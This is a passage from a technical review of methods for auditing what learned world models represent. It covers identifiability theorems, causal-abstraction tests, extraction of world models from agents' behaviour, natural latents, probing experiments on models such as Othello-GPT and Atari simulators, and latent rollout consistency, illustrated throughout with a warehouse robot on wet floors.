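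Zheng and colleagues prove that this method recovers every variable, up to its sign and its place in the list, if two conditions hold. First, no two variables can affect exactly the same set of readings, though the sets can overlap or one can contain the other. Second, the effects on a reading must not cancel in some fixed combination. The method needs no labels and works on an already trained network.

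The first condition could easily fail for the warehouse robot. If floor friction and payload both affect only the measured deceleration, DSReg can't separate them, because they affect the same set of readings. A load sensor would fix this, because the payload would then affect two readings and friction only one. DSReg also starts from a latent state that is correct up to a rotation, so if it relies on Klindt and colleagues' theorem for that, the theorem's Gaussian assumptions apply to it too. The variables it produces still have no names, so someone has to watch what changes with the seventh number, for example, to find out that it is velocity.

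### Learning what actions do

A world model must also predict the effects of actions. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, extend the theory to worlds of the form

z′ = Az + Ba + noise,

where a is the action and A and B are fixed matrices. They prove that training recovers both the state and the average effect of every action, up to a shared rotation, under two further conditions.

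One condition is that actions must vary *within each state*. Suppose the robot in the log brakes whenever a person is within 2 m and never brakes otherwise. Engineers then can't use the log to separate the effect of braking from the effect of anything else that happens near people, and a model fitted to it could predict almost anything for a robot that doesn't brake near a person. If the robot occasionally brakes late, the log contains some evidence about the effect of braking, but the evidence is weak. Zhang and colleagues show that a model can have a small error on its training data and a much larger one on actions it rarely saw. The ratio of the larger error to the smaller can grow in inverse proportion to the variation in the least-varied action. So a robot that behaves safely produces poor data for learning the effects of its safety behaviour. To get better data, the engineers would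 have to make it brake late on purpose, presumably using dummies instead of people.

The other condition concerns how predictable each true variable is, measured as the share of its variance that the current state and action predict. The smallest share must exceed the square of the largest, so if the largest is 0.9, the smallest must be more than 0.81. Otherwise the network may do better by storing a nonlinear function of something very predictable, such as the square of the robot's own position, than by storing a true variable that is hard to predict, such as where a pedestrian will step next.

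### Matching any network to any algorithm

These results apply to one family of training methods. A more common approach, which works with any trained network, is to guess that the network implements a small algorithm with named variables and test that guess. The auditor looks for an *alignment map*, a function that translates the network's internal state into those variables. She then checks whether interventions on the network have effects that correspond to those of interventions on the algorithm, as causal abstraction requires.

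The usual score is *interchange intervention accuracy*. The tester runs the network on two inputs, takes the part of the internal state that the map assigns to one variable, and replaces its value in the first run with its value from the second. The score is how often the network's output then matches the algorithm's output after the same replacement.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this test is empty if the map can be any invertible function. Every network then matches every algorithm for the same task, under five assumptions:

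- The possible inputs form a countable set, as texts do.
- Different inputs always produce different internal states, in every layer (*injectivity*).
- In every layer, some internal state leads to each possible output (*surjectivity*).
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

The paper argues that real networks come close to meeting the theorem's assumptions. If the input can still be recovered from the network's internal state, a powerful enough map can compute the algorithm's variable from that state, whether or not the network ever computes it. After the tester changes that variable, the map can pick an internal state that leads to the required output, so the map is performing the algorithm's computation.

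Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. In one task, a language model reads about two people, one of whom gives something to the other, and has to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, the order in which the names appear. The maps reached 100% accuracy on untrained language models with random weights. These models don't solve the task, so the experiment covers a case that the theorem does not.

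Results with simpler maps partly answer this objection. Linear maps, which can only rotate the internal state, did not score perfectly on random networks. In the largest model tested, with 410 million parameters, the linear score rose roughly in step with the model's own skill and was close to perfect only at the end of training. Nonlinear maps needed eight layers at the start of training but only one or two later. So training makes the variable easier to read, and an auditor can measure this by fitting the same kind of map to the trained network and to an untrained copy. A high score on the trained network means little if the untrained copy scores just as well.

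But linear maps can miss variables that a model stores. Sutter and colleagues trained a small network to tell whether two pairs of inputs are alike, meaning that the items are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With linear maps, the score for the intermediate comparisons (whether each pair is equal) fell substantially in the third layer, while with a powerful map it stayed nearly perfect in every layer. Perhaps the third layer stores the comparisons in a nonlinear form that the linear map can't recover, or perhaps the powerful map computes them itself. The score can't distinguish these explanations. The dilemma in the paper's title is that linear maps may overlook variables that are there, unrestricted maps will find any variable, and there is no principled way to choose a level of complexity in between.

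Klindt and colleagues proved that if the world is Gaussian and training succeeds, the objective forces the network to store the true variables linearly. An auditor of such a network therefore has a reason to use only linear maps. For other networks, she needs separate evidence about how they store information.

### What behaviour reveals

An auditor with no access to the internal state can still watch what the system does. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that the choices of a sufficiently capable agent determine a model of its environment. The agent must be able to pursue goals made of up to n steps in sequence, with a success rate of at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The auditor gives it either-or goals, in which it can satisfy one of two incompatible conditions. Its first action shows which it is pursuing, and therefore which is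 likelier to succeed. From enough of these choices she can estimate the probability P of any transition, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For an agent that handles 101-step goals with δ = 0.1, the estimate of a 5% transition probability is off by at most about 3 percentage points. For a transition with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the bound is about 5 in 1,000, so the estimate could be zero. An agent can be very capable without having learned about rare events, which include many hazards.

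The agent also has to plan ahead. Richens and colleagues show that if it cares only about the next state, its choices give no information about the probabilities, because the same choices can be optimal whatever the probabilities are. But the method works better than the theorem guarantees. In a random environment with 20 states, it recovered an accurate model on average from agents that failed completely at some goals.

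*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) starts from more information, the agent's *Q-values*. A Q-value is the total future reward the agent expects from an action in a given state. The method adjusts a candidate world model until it is consistent with the Q-values, the agent's policy and the known rewards. One goal may not be enough. In a maze with a single exit, the value of a square depends only on its distance from the exit, so an action's Q-value is the same whichever of two equally distant squares it leads to. If every action has only one possible result in each state, almost any single reward function without such ties is enough. If results are random, the theorem requires as many goals as there are states, or fewer if each action can lead to only a few of them.

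In practice a handful of goals can be enough. Letcher and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to reach four positions. Its Q-values were quite inaccurate, with a normalized error of 0.57, but the extracted world model had an error of only 0.00012. The model was good enough to plan movements to a target velocity, even though the arm had never been rewarded for reaching one. They also trained two agents to drive a car up a hill, one with goals for position and one with goals for velocity. The two extracted models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the truth. This is strong evidence that different goals can lead to the same model. But the models also shared nearly all of their error, so agreement between two models is weak evidence that either is right.

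Batra (2026), in *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, asks what an auditor can still recover from seeing only the best actions for every possible reward of a given form. The answer depends on what the reward can refer to.

| The reward depends on | Robot example | What the best actions reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The state | Being at the loading bay | Which policies are best for which rewards, and no more about the dynamics |
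| The state and the action | Braking at 2 m/s | Also how much better one action is than another, but not the transition probabilities |
| The state, the action and the next state | Braking at 2 m/s and then sliding past 2 m | Almost always the exact transition probabilities, if at least one state offers a choice |

With 10 states and two actions in each, a transition model has 180 free numbers, and a 90-dimensional family of different models leads to the same actions for every reward of the kind in the middle row. This doesn't contradict Richens and colleagues' result, because their goals can specify what should happen right after an action, as the rewards in the last row do.

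All of this work takes the auditor's list of states as given and fills in the probabilities of moving between them. If her list has no variable for the floor, the extracted model won't have one either, even if the agent treats wet and dry floors differently. The theorem also assumes that the agent can see the full state. Richens and colleagues point out that some causal links stay hidden, because if two variables change in the same time step, the transition probabilities usually fit either direction of cause. For the robot, they might not show whether the warning lamp depends on the mopping or the reverse. The extracted model also describes the environment, not necessarily what the agent believes about it. To recover those beliefs, the auditor has to assume that the agent acts almost optimally according to them.

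### Natural latents

Children learn new words from a few examples, which would be hard if they didn't already divide up the world much as adults do. So far, though, it seems that two good models could divide it up in completely different ways. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) look for conditions that guarantee that models divide it up similarly.

They consider two models, A and B, that predict the same two observed quantities, X₁ and X₂. Each model has its own hidden variable, Λ_A or Λ_B. The theorem has three conditions:

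- **Agreement:** both models give X₁ and X₂ the same joint probabilities.
- **Mediation:** in each model, X₁ and X₂ are independent once the hidden variable is known.
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone determines Λ_A, and so does X₂ alone.

If these hold, Λ_A is a function of Λ_B, so anyone who knows B's hidden variable can in principle work out A's. A variable that satisfies mediation and redundancy is a *natural latent*. The standard example is the temperature of a gas. It can be determined from any sizeable portion of the gas, and once it is known, the details of one portion don't help predict those of a distant one.

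The floor's condition can also be a natural latent. Let X₁ and X₂ be the robot's stopping distances in one aisle in the morning and in the afternoon. If the floor stays wet or dry all day and nothing else links the two records, the floor's condition can be inferred from either one. Any model that predicts both records correctly and accounts for their correlation must then represent the floor's condition in some form.

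The guarantee requires redundancy. Model B could use X₁ as its hidden variable, which trivially satisfies mediation. If X₁ doesn't determine Λ_A, then Λ_B doesn't either. The same argument applies to X₂.

*Natural Latents* requires mediation and redundancy to hold only approximately, but its theorems can fail if the two models agree only approximately, as any two real models do. Its authors acknowledged this possible failure in the comments when the paper appeared on the forum LessWrong. A variant based on Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that no computer can carry out, avoids the problem.

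The theorem applies only to models that agree about the observations, so it doesn't cover the model that worries a safety officer most. The robot model without a floor variable underestimates the chance of two slides in a row, and so disagrees with an accurate model. Two models that learned only from dry floors may agree exactly even though neither has a floor variable.

Redundancy also rules out many hazards, such as a puddle that affects only one stop, though not a floor that stays wet all day and affects many. One commenter on the LessWrong post similarly argued that people often care about things that ordinary sensors don't come close to determining. A weaker kind of natural latent covers more cases, but *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* explains that it guarantees only that Λ_A can be computed from Λ_B with some added noise. Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that the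 strict kind exists whenever the weak kind does, but the proof had a fatal flaw and the question is still open.

Finally, the theorem guarantees only that *some* function translates between the models. That function could be as complicated as the maps that Sutter and colleagues fitted to random networks. The mixtures (u, w) are a function of position and velocity (x, v), so a model that stores the mixtures satisfies the theorem as well as one that stores position and velocity.

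An auditor can still use it to decide what to look for. Any model that predicts observations well should represent a condition that persists across many of them, such as a floor that stays wet all day. If she can't find that condition in the latent state, either the model's predictions are worse than they seem or her probe is too weak to detect it. She can test the first possibility by checking whether the model, after one slide on the wet floor, predicts another.

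## Experiments that read variables out of a network's internal state

Theory rarely guarantees that a network stores a particular variable, but an auditor can test for it by experiment. She usually trains a *probe*, a small separate model that predicts a known quantity from the latent state. To find out whether the robot's world model represents floor friction, she would take these steps.

1. She runs the model on recorded episodes and saves the latent state h at every step, along with the friction y that someone measured there.
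2. She fits a probe, usually a linear one, ŷ = w·h + b, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in the latent state plus a constant.
3. She tests the probe on episodes she didn't use for fitting. (Neighbouring steps of one episode are nearly identical, so she has to split the data by episode.) The usual score is R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)², where ȳ is the average of y. A perfect probe scores 1, always guessing the average scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0.
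4. She compares the score with controls. A probe on an untrained copy of the network shows how much information gets through without any learning. A probe on the raw sensor readings shows whether friction was already easy to read from them. A probe fitted to shuffled friction values shows what score she could get by chance.
5. She shifts the latent state along the probe's direction, h′ = h + αw/‖w‖, and lets the model predict from there. If the model uses friction, a shift towards lower friction should lengthen the predicted stop by about the right amount, and an equally large shift in a random direction should not.

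A good probe score shows only that the latent state contains information about friction. The intervention in step 5 tests whether the model's predictions depend on that information.

### Othello

In the best-known early result, *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of Othello moves with legal ones. The model never saw a board, but a move in Othello can flip several of the opponent's pieces, so it is hard to tell which moves are legal without tracking the position. Non-linear probes of the model's activations predicted the contents of the squares with high accuracy, while linear probes did poorly.

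The forum post *Large language models learn to represent the world* also describes an intervention. The researchers searched for a change to the network's internal state that made the probes decode a slightly different board position, then let the network continue from the changed state. The network predicted moves that were legal in the altered position. This is good evidence that the network uses the board it stores, because its predictions changed in the specific way the new position required.

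The linear probes had failed because they were trained to read the wrong variable. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the network records whether a piece belongs to the player whose turn it is, not whether it is black or white. A piece is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn, and no weighted sum can compute that combination. Linear probes worked when trained to read "mine", "yours" and "empty", and Nanda and colleagues could control the model's moves by adding simple vectors to its internal state. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the work with seven language models and found that they learned very similar board features. It reported up to 99% accuracy in linking those features to the board without labelled examples.

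Othello is an unusually easy case, because the rules give the auditor a complete list of variables.

### Ball and paddle positions in two Atari models

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) applied the method to two world models that learn to simulate Atari games. IRIS turns each frame into 16 discrete tokens and predicts the next tokens with a transformer, the kind of network used in most language models. DIAMOND produces the next frame by gradually removing noise from an image. Zhang probed the models on 10,000 frames each from Breakout and Pong and took the true positions from the console's memory. The table gives the R² for Breakout at each model's best layer.

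| Variable | Raw pixels | IRIS, linear | IRIS, non-linear | DIAMOND, linear | DIAMOND, non-linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal | −1.31 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Ball, vertical | −0.48 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Paddle position | above 0.99 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| Score | above 0.99 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |

The near-perfect results for the paddle and the score are weak evidence about the models, because a probe on the raw pixels does just as well. The results for the ball are more informative, since the pixel probe fails completely there. In IRIS, though, most of the information about the ball's horizontal position is available before the transformer, which predicts what happens next. A probe on the output of the part that compresses each frame scores 0.83, and the transformer raises this only to 0.85.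 Zhang didn't probe velocities, though a model needs the ball's velocity to predict where it will go. In Pong, where the picture is simpler, linear probes scored at least 0.95 for the ball in both models.

In the best layers, non-linear probes improved on linear ones by at most 0.06 in IRIS and 0.10 in DIAMOND, so Zhang concludes that both models store these variables almost linearly. But in one of DIAMOND's later layers, a linear probe for the ball's horizontal position scored −0.27 and a non-linear one 0.91. Someone who had tried only the linear probe would have thought that the layer no longer encoded that position. The non-linear score doesn't prove that the layer encodes it either, because a flexible probe, like a powerful alignment map, may compute the variable itself instead of reading it from the layer.

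Zhang reports interventions on only one layer of IRIS, in Breakout. The further Zhang shifted the internal state along a probe's direction, the more the predicted tokens changed, with a correlation of at least 0.96. This is much weaker evidence that the model uses these variables than the Othello result, though Zhang takes it as confirmation. Pushing a network's state further in almost any direction is likely to change its output more, and Zhang doesn't report a comparison with random directions. The measure, KL divergence, also shows how much the prediction changed but not whether the predicted ball moved the right way. For shifts of the same size, the effect was 0.033 for the paddle and only 0.002 for the ball. Replacing the single token that covers the score and some of the bricks had an effect above 1.

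### How prediction targets affect what a probe can find

Zhang's variables are all visible on the screen, but others, such as floor friction, show up only in how things move. *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies such variables in PokeWorld, a simulated environment built for the purpose. A robot finger pushes an object whose mass, drag and stiffness differ from one episode to the next but never affect its appearance. Once the finger lets go, the object's speed after t seconds is v₀e^(−γt), where v₀ is its speed at release and γ is the drag. In half a second, a gliding object loses 22% of its speed at the lowest drag and 86% at the highest.

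A probe can fail because the quantity can't be inferred from the sensor data. To check for this, Tan and colleagues first trained a separate network to estimate each quantity from 16 steps of sensor data. Its score serves as a reference, though not a strict upper limit. They then trained world models that differed only in which sensors they received and which they had to predict. The table gives the R² of linear probes for periods when the finger touches the object.

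| What the model receives | What it must predict | Mass | Drag | Stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Future latent states | 0.13 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Camera, touch, finger motion | Future latent states | 0.21 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Camera | Future latent states and touch | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Camera, touch, finger motion | Future latent states, touch and finger motion | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
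| *Reference network with all the sensors* | | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.78 |

The model in the second row receives touch readings that reveal stiffness quite well, yet a probe can't recover stiffness from its latent state. Stiffness hardly changes how the object moves, so the model can predict future latent states without it. Once the model has to predict touch, stiffness becomes readable, even if the model receives only camera images. The effect also depends on how heavily training weights the moments of contact. As Tan and colleagues lowered that weight from 4 to 1, 0.25 and 0, the score for stiffness fell from 0.49 to 0.31, 0.10 and 0.

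Training can make a quantity harder to read from a network's internal state. On recordings from a real robot arm, a probe on an untrained network predicted the current force with an R² of 0.91. After training, the R² was −0.16 when force was not among the training targets and 0.88 when it was. Without the untrained network for comparison, the 0.88 would have suggested that training had made force readable. The trained model was better at predicting the force 0.4 seconds ahead, with an R² of 0.47 against 0.38.

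How far ahead a model predicts also affects how well position and velocity can be read from its state. In one comparison of camera-only models, a model that predicted only the next step scored 0.05 for position and 0.11 for velocity, while one that predicted 1, 4 and 16 steps ahead scored 0.90 for position and 0.35 for velocity. When the training term that keeps latent states close to a Gaussian was weakened, position was readable in both models, but the velocity score was still higher with the longer predictions, at 0.64 compared with 0.30.

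The same reasoning applies to the warehouse robot. When it brakes from 2 m/s, its positions on wet and dry floors differ by only 1.6 cm after a tenth of a second, but its stopping points differ by 2 m. Representing whether the floor is wet therefore does little to improve predictions a tenth of a second ahead. Engineers who want the model to keep that variable should train it to predict the whole stop, on data that include wet floors.

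### When a variable is readable but unused, or used but unreadable

Drag was hard to read in every model in the table, and a non-linear probe did even worse than the linear one, scoring 0.05 for the model in the fourth row. Because drag is hard to measure during contact, Tan and colleagues also looked at free glides. There the reference network recovered drag almost perfectly, and the linear probe did much better than it had during contact, though still well short of the reference.

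Yet the model's forecasts of these glides depended on drag almost exactly as they should. Tan and colleagues measure this with a slope ratio,

S = (change in the forecast per unit of drag) / (change in the true outcome per unit of drag),

which is 1 if the forecast responds to drag as the physics does and 0 if it ignores drag. For forecasts 16 steps ahead, S was 1.04, although the forecast distances were too short overall. So a failed probe doesn't show that a variable is absent.

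A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the variable, either. Tan and colleagues trained another model with extra targets designed to make drag readable. On the same glides, a probe recovered drag from it almost perfectly, but the model predicted that objects with *more* drag would glide *further*. Someone auditing with probes alone would have chosen this model. Similarly, a warehouse robot's model could clearly mark wet floors in its latent state yet predict shorter stopping distances on them.

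Whether a model uses a variable can also depend on the situation. When the finger had been pushing the object and then withdrew, the first model's forecasts hardly responded to drag, with S between −0.06 and −0.01 in three training runs. The likely reason is that the object has not yet started to slow down at the moment of release, so the model would need to have retained information about drag from earlier. Once the object is gliding, the model can continue the slowing trend. A robot model with the same weakness could predict the rest of a slide but not that the next stop on the same floor will also be long, which the robot needs to predict to choose a safe speed.

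Sometimes the latent state contains the information but the forecasting part of the network doesn't use it well. Tan and colleagues froze the latent states of the model with extra targets and trained new forecasting parts on top. Those trained to predict future latent states had a relative error of 0.34 on the effect of a push. Training them to predict the effect itself reduced the error to 0.19 and raised the response to the object's mass from 18% to 60% of the true response. PokeWorld is two-dimensional and the models have only about five million parameters, so the size of these gaps may not carry over to large models. But the experiments show that auditors need to test separately whether information can be read from the latent state and whether the network uses it.

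### Variables spread over dozens of dimensions

A further difficulty with larger models is that one physical quantity can occupy many dimensions of the internal state. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) froze networks from two families, V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2, and fitted probes at every layer. Both families learn from video by filling in hidden parts of it.

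One set of probes classified videos as possible or impossible. In the impossible videos, an object vanishes, changes shape or jumps to a different path. In the early layers of V-JEPA 2, the probes did little better than guessing. About a third of the way through the network, their accuracy jumped to between 85% and 95%, then declined towards the output. The largest VideoMAE-v2 model showed a similar jump, but the smaller ones showed no reliable jump.

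For the other probes, Joseph and colleagues made 392 simulated videos of a ball rolling in eight directions at seven speeds. Speed was readable from the earliest layers, but direction only became reliably so about a third of the way through the network. An auditor who probed only the last layer, which seems the natural place to look, would miss some of the physics the network had computed.

Joseph and colleagues found no sign that the ball's direction is stored once and used for everything, as it would be in a conventional physics program. In one V-JEPA 2 model, the dimensions that carried direction and those that separated possible from impossible videos overlapped by 7–13%, about as much as two random sets of dimensions would. They take this as evidence against a shared variable. The evidence would be stronger if all the impossible videos involved direction, but a video in which a ball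 vanishes can be recognized as impossible without knowing which way the ball was rolling.

The two abilities depended on some of the same computation. When Joseph and colleagues stopped the layers around the jump from combining information from nearby places and moments, the R² for direction fell from 0.97 to 0.14. Accuracy on impossible videos fell from 78% to 62%, while accuracy at classifying still images barely changed.

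To count the dimensions that carry direction, they trained a probe, removed the dimensions it used, trained another on what was left, and repeated this until the probes failed. Around the jump, direction was spread across roughly 40 to 50 separate features. They then tried to make the network represent every ball as moving at 90°. Shifting the state along a single probe's vector had little effect, but using 20 probes together reduced the average distance from the target angle from 82.9° to 11.9°.

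A second probe, which they had trained on different videos, measured that result. This rules out the possibility that the shift merely fooled the original probes. However, Joseph and colleagues didn't check whether the network would now predict the ball's next position along the new path, which is what step 5 of the method requires. (A follow-up, *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026), moves from probing to interventions on VideoMAE.)

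The finding also makes negative results harder to interpret. If an auditor shifts a latent state along one direction and the predictions don't change, the model may not use the variable, or it may store most of it elsewhere. Either could explain Zhang's small effect for the ball. Othello-GPT was easy to control with simple vectors, and Joseph and colleagues mention similar success with a network that had learned from physics simulations instead of video. The problem therefore seems to depend on what a model learns from and how.

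### Latent states that people can read

Engineers can avoid some of this searching if they design the latent state for human readers from the start. Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models*, propose four ways to do so:

- Divide the latent state into parts with separate jobs, such as the vehicle's own motion, its interactions with others, and everything else.
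- Make the latent state change as the physical quantity does. If someone shifts the picture to the left, the number for position should shift too, and changes that don't matter should leave it alone.
- Train with whatever labels exist, whether exact values, rough ranges or none. For example, engineers can estimate unlabelled velocities from labelled positions.
- Generate different parts of the predicted image with separate small networks, so that a verifier can check each one.

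Peper and colleagues tested these ideas on two standard control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft. Each of the first three reduced the error in predicting the physical state, although dividing the latent state helped mainly over longer horizons. Splitting up the image generator made it 28% smaller for the cart and 78% smaller for the lander. A standard image similarity score went from 0.997 to 0.996 for the cart but dropped from 0.87 to 0.63 for the lander, so their description of the image quality as comparable is fair only for the cart. They didn't try to verify any of the resulting models.

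Labelled numbers can also mislead people into thinking they see the whole state. The latent states in the first three tests have 64 numbers, but the lander has only eight physical variables. In the baseline model the other 56 numbers can hold anything, so a hazard could influence the predictions through them without appearing in the eight that people can read.

*Textual Belief States for World Models* (Gao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) closes this loophole by making the latent state a piece of text and requiring every prediction to be made from it. A language model reads the history of a text adventure game and writes a list of facts. It uses this list and the player's action to write the next list, then uses the new list to predict what the player will see. After the first list, the model has no access to the history, a constraint Gao and colleagues call *strict mediation*. A "leaky" version,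 which also has access to the history when it predicts, could make perfect predictions even if the list were a meaningless constant.

Under strict mediation, two histories that lead to the same list must get the same prediction, so the list is a state abstraction that people can read. It also comes with a guarantee:

I(next observation; history | list, action) ≤ ε.

The left side is the information about the next observation that is in the history but not in the list, and ε is the model's average prediction error, measured as a KL divergence. So if the predictions are accurate, the list leaves out little that matters for predicting the next observation, at least for the kinds of history in the data.

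Gao and colleagues compared the lists with the facts that the game engine needed to describe the next scene. Their score, F1, is 1 if the list contains exactly those facts and 0 if it contains none of them. For the hardest scenes in the game ScienceWorld, strict mediation raised a four-billion-parameter model's score from 0.37 to 0.57 and also improved its predictions. In another game, TextWorld, the score nine steps ahead rose only from 0.11 to 0.21, so most of what the lists should have contained was still missing or wrong.

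Text that people can read may also be false. In one of Gao and colleagues' examples, the player has just walked from a bathroom into a corridor. The leaky model's list still places the player in the bathroom. The strict model's list correctly places the player in the corridor, but it also includes the false claim that the cookbook is fried. Strict mediation ensures that the information passes through the words, but it does not ensure that the model uses those words as a reader would understand them. One of the training rewards encourages this by favouring lists that contain the facts in the predicted scene. Adding that reward raised the accuracy of predictions nine steps ahead from 0.35 to 0.54.

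*Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) makes the changes to the state readable too. Its model writes one edit to the state for each action, and a program applies the edits in sequence to produce the final state. A reader can then trace a wrong fact to the action whose edit introduced it. In one test case, this model predicted the scene better than a model with no written state, but it gave the player's score as 15 when it was 10.

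### Variables that nobody has named

Researchers have mostly had to rewrite their probing code for each kind of world model. *One Lens, Many Worlds* (Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) introduces WorldModelLens, an open-source library that offers the same probes and interventions for nine models, including IRIS and several versions of the Dreamer system. The library can replay a recorded episode with the latent state changed and show how the predicted future differs, which is the intervention an audit needs. It can also measure how far each predicted latent state is from the one inferred after the next observation, a one-step measure related to latent rollout consistency.

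The library is still at an early stage, and Challagundla and colleagues demonstrate it in depth on only one model, the image network I-JEPA. They studied its predictor, which predicts the latent states of hidden patches of an image. In three of the predictor's four layers, they found no reliable relation between the visible patches that received the most attention and those that most affected the prediction, so attention maps are a poor substitute for interventions.

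Even with better tools, researchers still have to choose what to look for. Tan and colleagues could probe for drag because they had put it into the simulator, and Gao and colleagues took the vocabulary for their lists from the games. Peper and colleagues rely on an expert to pick the physical variables. Even a well-chosen variable can fail if it is expressed in the wrong terms, as happened with "black" and "white" in Othello. WorldModelLens includes sparse autoencoders, which search a network's internal state for recurring patterns without any labels, but a person still has to work out what each pattern stands for.

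To probe the warehouse robot's model for the state of the floor, an auditor would first have to wet some floors, record which ones, and run the robot over them. She would do that only if she already suspected that the floor mattered.

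## Experiments that test a network's groupings, dynamics and causal links

Suppose the auditor wets some floors, and a probe reads friction accurately from the robot model's latent state. The model could still get stopping distances wrong. The friction value might drift as the model runs forward, so that a predicted stop begins on a wet floor and ends on a dry one. The model might predict the same stop for two floors that its latent state represents differently. Or it might lengthen the stop whenever the warning lamp is on, regardless of the floor. A probe reads one moment at a time, so it can miss all of these faults. To find them, researchers run the model forward, compare how it treats pairs of situations, or edit one variable and see which others change.

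### Faithful latent models

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, set out what it would take for a latent state to follow the world exactly. Let f be the world's true dynamics, so that action a turns state s into f(s, a), and let f̂ be the dynamics that the network has learned for its latent state. Let r(s) be the latent state that the network computes from its observations when the true state is s. The model is *faithful* if it meets two conditions:

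- **Consistent dynamics:** f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a)) for every state s and action a.
- **Full state:** different true states always give different latent states.

Under the first condition, encoding the current state and then advancing the model one step gives the same latent state as advancing the world one step and then encoding the result. Homomorphisms and causal abstractions involve the same kind of comparison between two orders of operations.

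*Latent rollout consistency* (LRC) measures how far a network falls short of the first condition. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider start the network at the beginning of a recorded episode, give it the recorded actions, and let it predict H steps ahead without further observations. They then compare the predicted latent state ẑ with the state z that the network infers from what really happened:

LRC(H) = 1 − Σ(z − ẑ)² / Σ(z − z̄)².

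Both sums run over all episodes and all numbers in the latent state, and z̄ is each number's average across episodes at step H. LRC is thus the same kind of score as a probe's R², written as a percentage.

A network can easily score well if its latent state hardly reflects the world, so Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also fit probes for positions and velocities. Variables that vary little also have little effect on the score. If only one stop in twenty is on a wet floor, a model could mispredict the floor's condition and still score well, so an auditor should score the wet-floor episodes separately.

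A test without any learned network shows how probes and LRC can give different results. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave a planner an exact simulator of a pole on a cart, then added noise to either the dynamics or the encoder. With noisy dynamics, a probe could still read the state perfectly, but LRC and the planner's reward fell together. With exact dynamics and a noisy encoder, LRC collapsed while the reward could stay high. A low LRC therefore shows that something is wrong with the predictions, but the controller may still work.

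### High reward with poor predictions

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested three families of model. DreamerV3 learns to reconstruct its observations and to predict reward. TD-MPC2 learns to predict reward without reconstructing its observations. LeWM learns only to predict its own next latent state, and a separate planner uses it afterwards. The tasks were swinging up a pendulum, swinging up a pole on a moving cart (CartPole), and moving the tip of a two-jointed arm to a target (Reacher). The researchers trained each family separately on the true state and on images, and computed LRC on 1,000 episodes of varied random actions per task. The table gives some of the CartPole results.

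| Model | Input | LRC, 10 steps | LRC, 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | True state | 95.2% | 81.9% | 871 |
| TD-MPC2 | True state | 97.4% | 83.4% | 878 |
| TD-MPC2 | One image and the true velocities | 79.5% | 5.0% | 865 |
| LeWM | True state | 100.0% | 99.9% | 757 |
| LeWM | One image and the true velocities | 99.3% | 94.4% | 195 |

In the third row, TD-MPC2 earned almost as much reward as it did with the true state, although its predictions 30 steps ahead were barely better than guessing the average. With three images and no velocities, its LRC was only 29.6% even at 10 steps. LeWM showed the opposite pattern with three images, with an LRC of 96.7% at 10 steps but a reward of only 151.

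TD-MPC2 can do well with a poor model because its training also produces a policy and a value network, which can pick good actions without accurate long predictions. Letcher and colleagues extracted an accurate world model from an agent's Q-values, which fits this explanation. Because an agent can act well with a poor model, a robot's skill at stopping is weak evidence in an audit of its world model. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also questions the common assumption that lower prediction error leads to better control.

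LeWM's low reward is harder to explain. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider point out that swinging up the pole takes longer than 30 steps, so consistency over 30 steps may not be enough. Most of the problem probably lies in what LeWM learns from images rather than in the planner, because their planning method earned 757 when LeWM received the true state. The method also scored every step of each plan. Vesessook and Yang, in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, found that this largely fixes a planning failure that can occur with models of this type when the planner scores only the last state of each plan and the controller makes a new plan before reaching it.

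### Missing velocities and awkward coordinates

Images are harder partly because a single image doesn't show how fast anything is moving. Relative to a probe fitted to shuffled labels, probes had errors of 0–7% for positions in most conditions and 3–22% for velocities. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore gave the image-based CartPole models the true velocities at the start of each prediction. With three images, this raised TD-MPC2's LRC at 10 steps from 29.6% to 80.8%, and LeWM's from 96.7% to 99.6%. DreamerV3's fell from 63.8% to 37.9%, possibly because the velocities reached the part of the network that interprets observations but not the part that predicts. Even with velocities, TD-MPC2 remained far less consistent at 30 steps than when given the true state, as the table shows.

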